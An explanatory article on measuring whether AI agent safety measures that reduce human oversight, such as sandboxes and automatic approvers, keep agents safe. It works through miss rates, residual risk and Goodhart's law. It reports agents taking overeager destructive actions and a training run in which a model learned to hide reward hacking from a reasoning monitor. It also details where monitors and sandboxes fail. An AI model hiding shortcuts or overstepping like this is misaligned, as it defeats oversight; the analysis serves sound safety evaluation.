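# How to judge a safety measure that reduces human oversight: load metrics, missed harm and residual risk

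## What oversight load is and how its reduction is reported

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending data over a network. Some of these actions can do damage, so the people who deploy agents usually have someone answer permission requests, look into alerts or review the finished work. Oversight load is the amount of this human work that a system requires. A load metric measures the work or the delay it causes. Examples include permission prompts per session, task completion time and the escalation rate, which is the share of decisions that an automated system passes to a person.

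*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found some form of human control in all of them; 15 asked for approval while the agent was working. Developers have good reasons to reduce this oversight work, and when they do, they tend to report the result as a load metric. Such a metric doesn't show whether the agent is at least as safe as before.

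### The permission prompt

Most published figures concern coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro. A programmer types a request like "fix the failing test", and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. In its most cautious setting, the agent stops before any action that could change something and waits for the programmer to approve or reject it.

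Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for Claude Code. The agent is about to run a project's tests. A box appears with the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that executes typed commands), a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. Under the question "Do you want to proceed?" the user has four options:

- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`
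- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place
- no

If the user picks the second option, Claude Code saves it as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository (the store of a project's code and its history). A plain "no" stops the agent, but if the user types a comment with the "no", the agent receives it as the reason and carries on. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, normally run without a prompt. This ask-first setting is now called Manual. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode instead.

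Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, adapted from an internal incident log, of what a person should catch at these prompts. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent issued a delete command for the branches on the shared server, though the user may have had only local copies in mind. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was. Anthropic attributes such actions to overeagerness or honest mistakes. The other two causes it lists are prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and a model with a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

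An approval prompt may give the user little information because it shows the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports in that paper's analysis, 31 involved an approval prompt too uninformative for the user to judge the command.

The prompts are also frequent. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, found that Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions by the agent) over one week of command-line sessions. Wang and colleagues report that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every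 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

### Ways of cutting the work

One way to have an agent ask for approval less often is to use a sandbox, a technical boundary that makes fewer actions dangerous by limiting which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the standard local setup, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, with network access off, and it asks only when it needs to go beyond those limits. The operating system enforces the limits on macOS, Linux and Windows (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*), so they do not depend on the model behaving well.

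An automatic approver is a model or a set of rules that answers the agent's permission requests in place of a person, allowing or blocking each proposed action. A saved "don't ask again" rule is a crude example. Newer approvers use a second language model. In Kiro, the user's own rules apply first, and the model reviews whatever they don't cover. It allows routine actions, blocks those it classes as unsafe and escalates unclear ones to the user. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review work in broadly similar ways. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to proceed. Claude Code and Kiro both involve the user again after three blocks in a row.

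In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the agents tended towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts with a lot of user control, or automatic review with little user control or transparency.

Alert filtering comes from security operations, where analysts examine warnings from software that monitors an organisation's computers. A filter closes, groups or ranks the warnings so that fewer reach a person. Alerts about AI agents now require the same work. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI triage agent that examines alerts about unusual Codex activity on a machine. The triage agent uses logs of the original request, the actions and the approval decisions to work out what the user and Codex were trying to do.

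The remaining option is to let the agent finish and then check the result. Claude Code has a mode that edits and deletes files in the project folder without asking, leaving the user to review the changes afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. Checking afterwards suits changes that a person can undo, but it is too late to protect a password that has already leaked.

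### Three reported reductions, and what they leave open

Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reported that Codex sessions under OpenAI's Auto-review stop for human approval "roughly 200x less often" than under manual approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that, among business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes proposed for merging into a project). The first two figures count interruptions, while the third counts output, on the reasoning that an agent gets more done when it waits less.

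Codex has a setting, nicknamed `--yolo`, that removes both the sandbox and the approvals. A session in that mode produces no approval prompts, a 100% reduction, which is larger than either the 84% or the 200-fold reduction. Pull requests would presumably rise too, because the agent would never wait for anyone. Judged by any one of the three figures alone, an agent with no oversight would therefore rank above the product that figure describes.

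The OpenAI post and Anthropic's post on auto mode both report safety test results alongside their load figures. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped". That claim needs its own evidence, which the factor of 200 doesn't provide. A study can collect both kinds of evidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three permission systems and records the number of prompts and the time users spend on them separately from the share of overreaching actions that each system blocks.

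A heavy load is not a sign of safety either. A prompt protects someone only if the user reads it and would refuse a bad request, and users may not reliably do so. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the researchers suspect that the last figure is too low. This decline in attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests is called habituation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer may be clicking without looking and approve a dangerous request late in the queue, even though most people would call that guard safer. In Turan's simulation, the best results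 came at an escalation rate below the maximum. But the simulation assumes the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so it makes the effect plausible without establishing its size.

A heavy load also leads people to bypass oversight. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had rules allowing every command that begins with "python", which covers nearly anything. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with all checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts, and the equivalent share in Kiro was 13.4%. An automatic approver gives these users more oversight than they had, even though its load metric makes it look like less.

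### Catches, misses and residual risk

If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so high approval rates don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though they are often cited as proof. Users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code and 97.1% in Kiro. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they can evidently say no.

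Distinguishing a careful reviewer from a careless one requires knowing whether each action was harmful and whether the check stopped it. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check stops the action | 18 (catches) | 12 (false blocks) |
| Check lets it through | 2 (misses) | 968 (correct approvals) |
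| Total | 20 | 980 |

Four rates follow from the table.

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful before any check: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the check stops: 18 of 20, or 90%. Researchers also call it recall.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through: 2 of 20, or 10%. It always equals one minus the catch rate, and its other name is the false-negative rate.
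- The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the check stops or flags: 12 of 980, or about 1.2%. Its other name is the false-positive rate.

This reviewer approved 97% of the 1,000 requests (970) and stopped 90% of the 20 harmful actions. A second reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would stop, on average, only 0.6 of the 20 harmful actions, or 3%.

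How a rate should be read depends on its denominator. The first reviewer let through 10% of harmful actions, yet only 0.2% of approved actions (2 of 970) were harmful. The second figure sounds far better, but it is small mostly because few actions were harmful in the first place.

The table also doesn't record load. A person who answers 1,000 prompts and an automatic approver that handles all 1,000 without asking anyone could produce the same four numbers. Switching the checks off moves every action into the "Check lets it through" row, so the false-block rate, the catch rate and the number of prompts are all zero.

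The columns are less reliable than they look because someone has to decide which actions count as harmful. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did, but any miss rate depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the actions.

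Rates still leave out how bad a miss is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Residual risk combines the two for whatever remains once all checks have acted:

residual risk = number of actions × base rate × miss rate × average severity of a missed action

In the example, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 gives two expected misses. If each takes an hour to repair, the residual risk is two hours of repair work. If one of them wipes a customer database, the harm is disastrous even though the miss rate is still 10%. Severity has to be averaged over only the missed actions, since they may be milder or worse than the ones a check stops.

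The load-reducing measures affect different terms of this product. An automatic approver raises or lowers the miss rate. A sandbox mostly limits severity, by putting valuable things out of reach. Review at the end also lowers severity, but only for damage that someone can still reverse. The number of actions can change too. If an agent that no longer waits for answers takes twice as many actions, the expected misses rise from two to four with every rate in the table unchanged.

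## Finding out why the number of requests fell

Suppose a team's coding agent asked for permission 500 times last month and 50 times this month. The residual risk may have gone down, stayed the same or gone up, depending on why the agent asked less often. Five causes explain most drops like this, and each leaves different evidence.

| Cause of the fall | Example | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
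| The check flags fewer harmless actions | A rule lets `npm test` run without asking | Run last month's actions through the new check. The ones it newly lets through are harmless, and it still stops test items made to look dangerous |
| The agent proposes fewer harmful actions | A new model no longer guesses which job to cancel | Take samples of proposed actions from both months, on similar tasks, and label them before any check has acted |
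| A sandbox contains the harm | Commands run without asking, but only inside the project folder | The sandbox's settings, proof that it was running, and its log of blocked attempts |
| Review moves elsewhere or later | A second model answers the prompts, or the user reads the changes at the end | A record of who judged each action and when, plus all the time people spent, including interruptions and final review |
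| Someone drops the check | A user starts sessions in the mode that skips permission prompts | The history of settings and rules, and actions for which no record of any decision exists |

A drop in the number of requests can have several causes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits a file and before it runs most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews most shell commands but not edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later through version control. So switching to auto mode reduces requests both because review of these edits is left until later and because a model reviews most shell commands instead of the user.

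The number of requests can also fall because the unit of counting changed. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes code that makes several tool calls. According to *Choose a permission mode*, from Anthropic, the second model checks the code once, before it runs, and doesn't check the calls inside it, so ten reviews can become one even though the agent takes the same ten actions. The count may also fall because the agent did less work, which is why *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also records whether the agent completed the actions its task required.

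### What the number of flags depends on

A flag, here, is any action that a check stops, whether it then asks a person or simply refuses. Take N actions with base rate b, and a check with catch rate c and false-block rate f. N·b of the actions are harmful, and the check flags a share c of them. The remaining N·(1−b) are harmless, and the check flags a share f of those. The misses are the harmful actions that it doesn't flag. This gives two formulas:

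flags = N[b·c + (1−b)·f]

misses = N·b·(1−c)

The earlier example of 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, comes out at 18 + 12 = 30 flags and 2 misses.

The catch rate c appears in both formulas, but the first multiplies it by b, so c hardly affects the number of flags when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and that the check wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and the check raises about 40 false flags. The total is about 50 flags if the check catches all 10 harmful actions, and about 40 if it misses all 10. A rise in the false-block rate from 0.4% to 0.5% would hide this difference by adding about 10 false flags. Chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about six in either direction.

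If the agent in this example stopped proposing harmful actions altogether, the number of requests would fall by at most ten. Fewer harmful proposals therefore can't be the main cause of an 84% or 200-fold drop in requests unless a large share of the agent's actions was harmful to begin with.

A flag count that stays above zero is also weak evidence that the approver is catching harmful actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial by auto mode, and takes this as evidence that the approver is doing "real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session in which the approver reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996^26, if the errors are independent). An approver that recognised no harmful actions would produce the same 10%. Gusto's denials may well have been correct, but someone would have to read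 them to find out.

### Anthropic's two-stage approver

Auto mode shows how the number of flags can fall while the number of misses rises. Its reviewing model works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model gets the same input and reasons before it decides. The second stage can release flagged actions but can't flag any that the filter let through, so it will tend to lower both the number of flags and the number of catches.

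In March 2026 Anthropic published false-block and miss rates for the filter alone and for both stages together. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions with an assumed base rate of 0.1%, or 10 harmful actions.

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 849.2 | 40.0 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
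| All flags | about 858 | about 48 |
| Expected misses | 0.66 | 1.7 |

Flags fall by 94%, but expected misses rise by a factor of about 2.6. Someone who read only the row of flags would not see that rise.

In Claude Code, the filter passes its flags to the second stage and the final denials go back to the agent, so users never faced 858 prompts. The flag count is the number of prompts a person would have to review if every flag became a prompt. With a person reviewing them, the two-stage version might even be safer than the filter alone. It produces about 780 fewer flags for each additional miss, and roughly one flag in six is a real danger, compared with about one in ninety for the filter alone. A reviewer who finds real dangers that often may well read more carefully, but neither formula measures whether they do.

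The calculation also combines rates from different datasets. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, while the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so a single action changes a miss rate by almost two percentage points. Using both in one formula assumes that the two datasets represent the same stream of work. The base rate is also an assumption, but it matters less for the comparison because at a base rate of 1%, expected misses would go from 6.6 to 17, which is the same factor of 2.6.

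*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users whose attention wears down over a session of ten tasks, so that each prompt makes them more likely to approve the next one. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important. As in Turan's simulation, the fatigue is an assumption. The ranking of the approval policies also changed with the fatigue settings, so the result shows only what could happen.

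### The same requests, a different reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Codex's Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which ran without approval. The other 720 had to cross its boundary, and under manual approval each would have interrupted the user. Under Auto-review, a second agent judged all 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

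A drop from 720 interruptions to 3 is a 240-fold reduction, consistent with the "roughly 200x" in the same post. According to the post, the snapshot is illustrative, and the ratios depend on the use case, environment and sandbox configuration.

The roughly 200-fold reduction comes entirely from moving decisions from a person to a model. The sandbox handles 93% of the actions, but it is there in both modes, so those 9,280 actions wouldn't have produced a prompt under manual approval either. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The feature opens no extra folders and no network access.

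The swap's effect on safety depends on how many harmful requests each reviewer would stop, which the snapshot doesn't show. If 5 of the 720 requests were harmful and the model denied all 5, plus 2 harmless ones, it would have made 7 denials and missed nothing. If 12 were harmful and the model denied only 5 of them, plus 2 harmless ones, the counts would still be 7 denials and 713 approvals, but it would have missed 7 harmful requests. OpenAI's evidence on catch rates comes from separate tests, largely on synthetic cases.

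The formulas also apply to the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Auto-review doesn't examine them, so its catch rate there is zero. If 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful on both sides of the boundary, about nine harmful actions would run without review inside the sandbox, while the 720 requests at the boundary would include fewer than one. The true base rates are unknown and probably differ between the two sides, but most of the harmful actions could easily be inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent might act there. The case for not reviewing those actions depends on how little damage they can do.

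### What a sandbox removes and what it leaves exposed

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes two modes for Claude Code's sandbox. In auto-allow mode, shell commands that can run inside the sandbox do so without a prompt. Commands that need something outside it, such as a network domain that nobody has approved yet, go through the normal permission request. A few commands, such as one that would delete the user's home directory, always trigger a prompt. In regular mode, even sandboxed commands trigger the normal prompts. Both modes place the same limits on file and network access, so the number of prompts can't measure how tightly the sandbox restricts commands.

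Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and denies network access by default. Anthropic's post reports an 84% fall in prompts but gives no sample size or denominator, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is per session, per command or per hour of work, or whether users were doing the same kind of tasks before and after. There is still a sensible safety argument for the reduction, because the prompts disappeared for commands that could no longer reach most of what they might damage. That argument is about the severity of harm, so checking it requires a list of what the agent can still reach.

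By default, sandboxed commands can change anything in the project folder, read most of the files on the computer, and connect to any approved domain. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. In a case that a third party reported to Anthropic, files leaked through an approved domain that its office agent, Claude Cowork, needed to function, and Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had "worked perfectly".

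Claude Code's built-in sandbox also has gaps in what it covers. It restricts shell commands and the processes they start, but the agent's file-editing tools run outside it under ordinary permission rules, and servers that connect the agent to other software run on the computer without sandbox restrictions. For unattended work, Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine, which separate it more strongly from the rest of the computer.

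Someone should also confirm that the sandbox was on. If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Anthropic offers a separate tool that can sandbox the whole program, and warns users that starting without errors doesn't prove their settings loaded. A log of blocked attempts is better evidence, and Anthropic advises users to review it. If the log is empty, the agent may have stayed within the limits, or the limits may never have applied.

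Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from monitoring software, which will then raise fewer alerts whatever the agent does. Claude Cowork first ran inside a virtual machine, and customers' security teams found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic's remedy lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but the company concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

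### Telling a contained action from a dropped check

A saved "always allow" rule can produce the same fall in approval prompts as a sandbox. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by what the agent can then do without review, which the rule silently expands and a correctly configured sandbox keeps within bounds. A reviewer can tell which one happened by comparing what the agent could reach without approval before and after the prompts fell.

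Narrow rules are mostly harmless. OpenAI recommends them to reduce the number of reviews, and suggests rules for exact commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. It warns against rules that cover every command that begins with `python` or `curl`, because broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to enforce.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rule letting shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. The total share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This growth would tend to reduce the average number of prompts per session even if Anthropic didn't change the product, so someone comparing the numbers before and after a feature's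 release might wrongly credit the feature with the fall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of file mishaps, and 80 of them involved users who had switched to automatic approval of everything. These reports don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran in that mode without trouble. They also don't show that the same users would have stopped the damage if they had been prompted for approval.

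### Oversight that moves to a later point

Some users stop answering prompts and start watching the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, which a count of approvals alone would miss. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

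Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approved actions by hand partly because that was the default setting at the time. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because many who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it by then.

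Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than preventing harm. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These categories don't show how often a user stopped a harmful action. A few months later, Anthropic called this kind of supervision fallible because it depends on users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent drifts, and because the commands are getting harder to follow.

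The autonomy study also found that interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably intervened less partly because they had less to correct. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and a session can succeed at its task and still expose a password.

Other users wait until the end to review the agent's work, for instance by letting Claude Code edit files without asking. This is too late to prevent irreversible actions, and the review covers only what is still visible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, a command that sends a file to an outside server doesn't change the program, so even a careful reader of the finished code would find nothing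 wrong.

It is hard to say how often it is too late to undo an action. In the autonomy study, Claude classed 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, or 80 in every 10,000, as irreversible. The calls came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and Claude couldn't see the wider systems in which those agents ran. A team that moves review to the end could keep prompts for irreversible actions and drop them elsewhere.

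### When extra checks save time

Completion time works as a load metric only if fewer checks make the work faster. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, found a case in which fewer checks made the work slower. In the study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant worked under two conditions. In one, they checked the result only at the end, and in the other, the system also paused at selected points and asked them to confirm the work so far.

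The researchers chose those points with a model of how people deal with an agent's mistakes. A user who finds the result wrong goes back to the last step they confirmed and looks through the later steps until they find the first bad one. They correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. Each additional check takes time, but it also shortens the search and the redoing if there is an error. The expected cost of going from one check to the next is roughly:

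time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the steps)

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps between checks. In the model of the shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of the eight steps right, so the chance of a flawless run was 0.875^8, or about 34%. An algorithm then worked backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

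With the intermediate checks, average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming, but 17% less time finding errors and 22% less time having the agent redo its work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the version with more checks.

The gain was about 29% for errors early in the task and about 2% for errors in the middle. When the error came late, the additional checks made the task 4.5% slower, since there was little left to redo. The design also favoured checking, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With an agent that seldom fails, most checks would only add time. The study compared the additional checks with a single check at the end, so it provides no support for a prompt before every action.

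Zhou and colleagues measured completion time, not harm, and having to redo a shopping cart is a mild consequence. But their experiment is useful for reading a load report because human checks went up while completion time went down. A faster agent may have fewer checks or more checks in better places, and a reader can't tell which from completion time alone.

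## When fewer interventions becomes the target

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once governments relied on them to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The number of permission prompts may be a fair guide to how often an agent does something questionable, as long as nobody is trying to lower that number. Once a team's success depends on lowering it, the team can do so by improving the agent or, more quickly, by removing checks.

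Removing a check reduces prompts immediately, but the added harm can take months to become visible. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, one of them harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful actions. On average, one gets through every ten weeks. The team then switches to a check that produces far fewer prompts but catches only 80% of harmful actions, so one gets through every five weeks. The team sees the drop in prompts on the first day. Expected misses rise from 1.3 to 2.6 per quarter, but there is about a 27% chance that the team will see no more than one in the first quarter, which would look normal. That assumes someone notices every miss, and a leaked file may have no visible effect for months. Security analysts face a similar problem when their managers judge them by how many alerts they close.

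Describing this incentive is easier than establishing whether it has done damage in practice. The longest record comes from self-driving cars.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often a safety driver had to take over. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" that the test driver take control. For cars without a driver, it covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

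Other people soon used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, ranked Waymo first for 2020 with 29,945 miles, Cruise second with 28,520 and AutoX "a distant third" with 20,367. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited an earlier set of reports as evidence that the cars still needed human drivers. In those reports, Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles and Delphi had 178 in 3,125 miles.

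A company could raise its miles per disengagement without making its cars safer. It could test on easier roads. It could tell safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. It could also decide that safe operation hadn't "required" a particular takeover. The rule left room for this because its text covers only takeovers that safety required. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule in its *Final Statement of Reasons* as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". If the regulation and the DMV's description differ on precautionary takeovers, two companies could easily have counted them differently in good faith.

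A company could also drive where it didn't have to report interventions. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports left out private roads, other states, simulation and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. The reports therefore excluded paid taxi service. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a 2024 bill, listed this gap among its reasons for changing the law.

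The companies themselves were the loudest critics. The law firm Fenwick collected their objections in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. One chief executive called the reports "woefully inadequate" as a signal of whether a car was ready for commercial use, and Waymo wrote that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Companies have an interest in reporting less, but Waymo had usually ranked first on this metric, so a poor ranking doesn't explain its objection.

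Cruise was only 5% behind Waymo in 2020, and what happened to it later suggests that the ranking could predict little. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that in October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began, and Cruise never regained permission to run without a human operator. By September 2025, Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. One crash three years later doesn't prove that the 2020 figures were wrong, and Cruise lost its permit partly because of how it acted after the crash. Still, the figures gave no warning to anyone who took them to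 mean that the two companies were about equally ready.

California's experience suggests that the figure could improve for so many reasons other than safer driving that nobody could tell which one applied. None of these sources shows that a company deliberately gamed its count.

### What replaced the reports

In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that dropped disengagement reports on the grounds that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report several other things, along with total miles driven:

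- Immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- Hard braking during testing, when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.
- Takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the car from reliably doing its part of the driving.
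- Crashes, whichever permit the company holds.

The rule on immobilisations addresses harm that had gone unrecorded. Before the rule, the DMV knew of stranded cars only through social media and the news, according to the State Assembly. San Francisco's transportation authority had warned in 2023 that it was probably hearing of only a fraction of incidents, because most happened late at night with few people around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911.

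Hard braking is better defined than a disengagement because a sensor can measure it and nobody has to judge whether it was necessary. It is also plausibly linked to harm, since 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a company that wanted to report fewer hard-braking events could make its cars brake slightly more gently, even in emergencies when they should brake hard.

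The measure of system failures is the closest successor to the old one, and companies asked for it. Industry commenters told the DMV that it would avoid burdensome reporting of routine takeovers. It probably removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove cases where the software misjudged a cyclist without malfunctioning, if a company doesn't class that as a failure.

It is harder for a company to redefine crashes than disengagements, because a disengagement records a supervisor's decision, while a crash happens whether or not anyone is supervising. During testing, though, the crash rate depends on both the car and its safety driver. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every hour can have a clean record if the driver is good. Disengagements were a poor attempt to measure what the car would have done alone. Once the driver is gone, the crash rate measures that directly.

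Comparing robotaxis' crash rate fairly with that of human drivers requires similar roads and the same threshold of severity. Context's *Make or brake*, a news report, counted 102 crashes in about 6 million miles for Waymo and Cruise, or one every 60,000 miles. That rate isn't directly comparable with one from police records, because people often don't report minor bumps and the robotaxis drove mostly in cities. Companies have reported more than 2,000 crashes to the federal regulator from California, Arizona and Texas, but only 218 injury crashes nationwide since 2021, of which seven caused serious injuries. A rate for all crashes therefore mostly measures minor contact. There are so few serious injuries that their rate takes years to become informative.

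### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

People might have lowered California's count on purpose. In a case at Google, a training process lowered a similar count with nobody intending it.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to earn a good training score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could therefore lose points for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one.

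According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, features of the solutions that tend to go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

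Putting the last two figures together gives a rough idea of what a monitor would have faced. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. This estimate assumes that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as suspicious features, which is only approximately right. A team that searched the reasoning for hacking-related terms would have had far fewer passages to examine and might have reported a 61% improvement while the model was cheating more.

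Google also did a comparable run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. The comparison is still the clearest evidence of Goodhart's law in this section, because the California record has no comparison group.

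### Faster code review

Completion time can become a target in the same way. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Each project went through three periods: one with no generative AI reviewers, one in which language models commented on code, and one in which AI agents could also look up the project's files and run tools. The study measured the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed.
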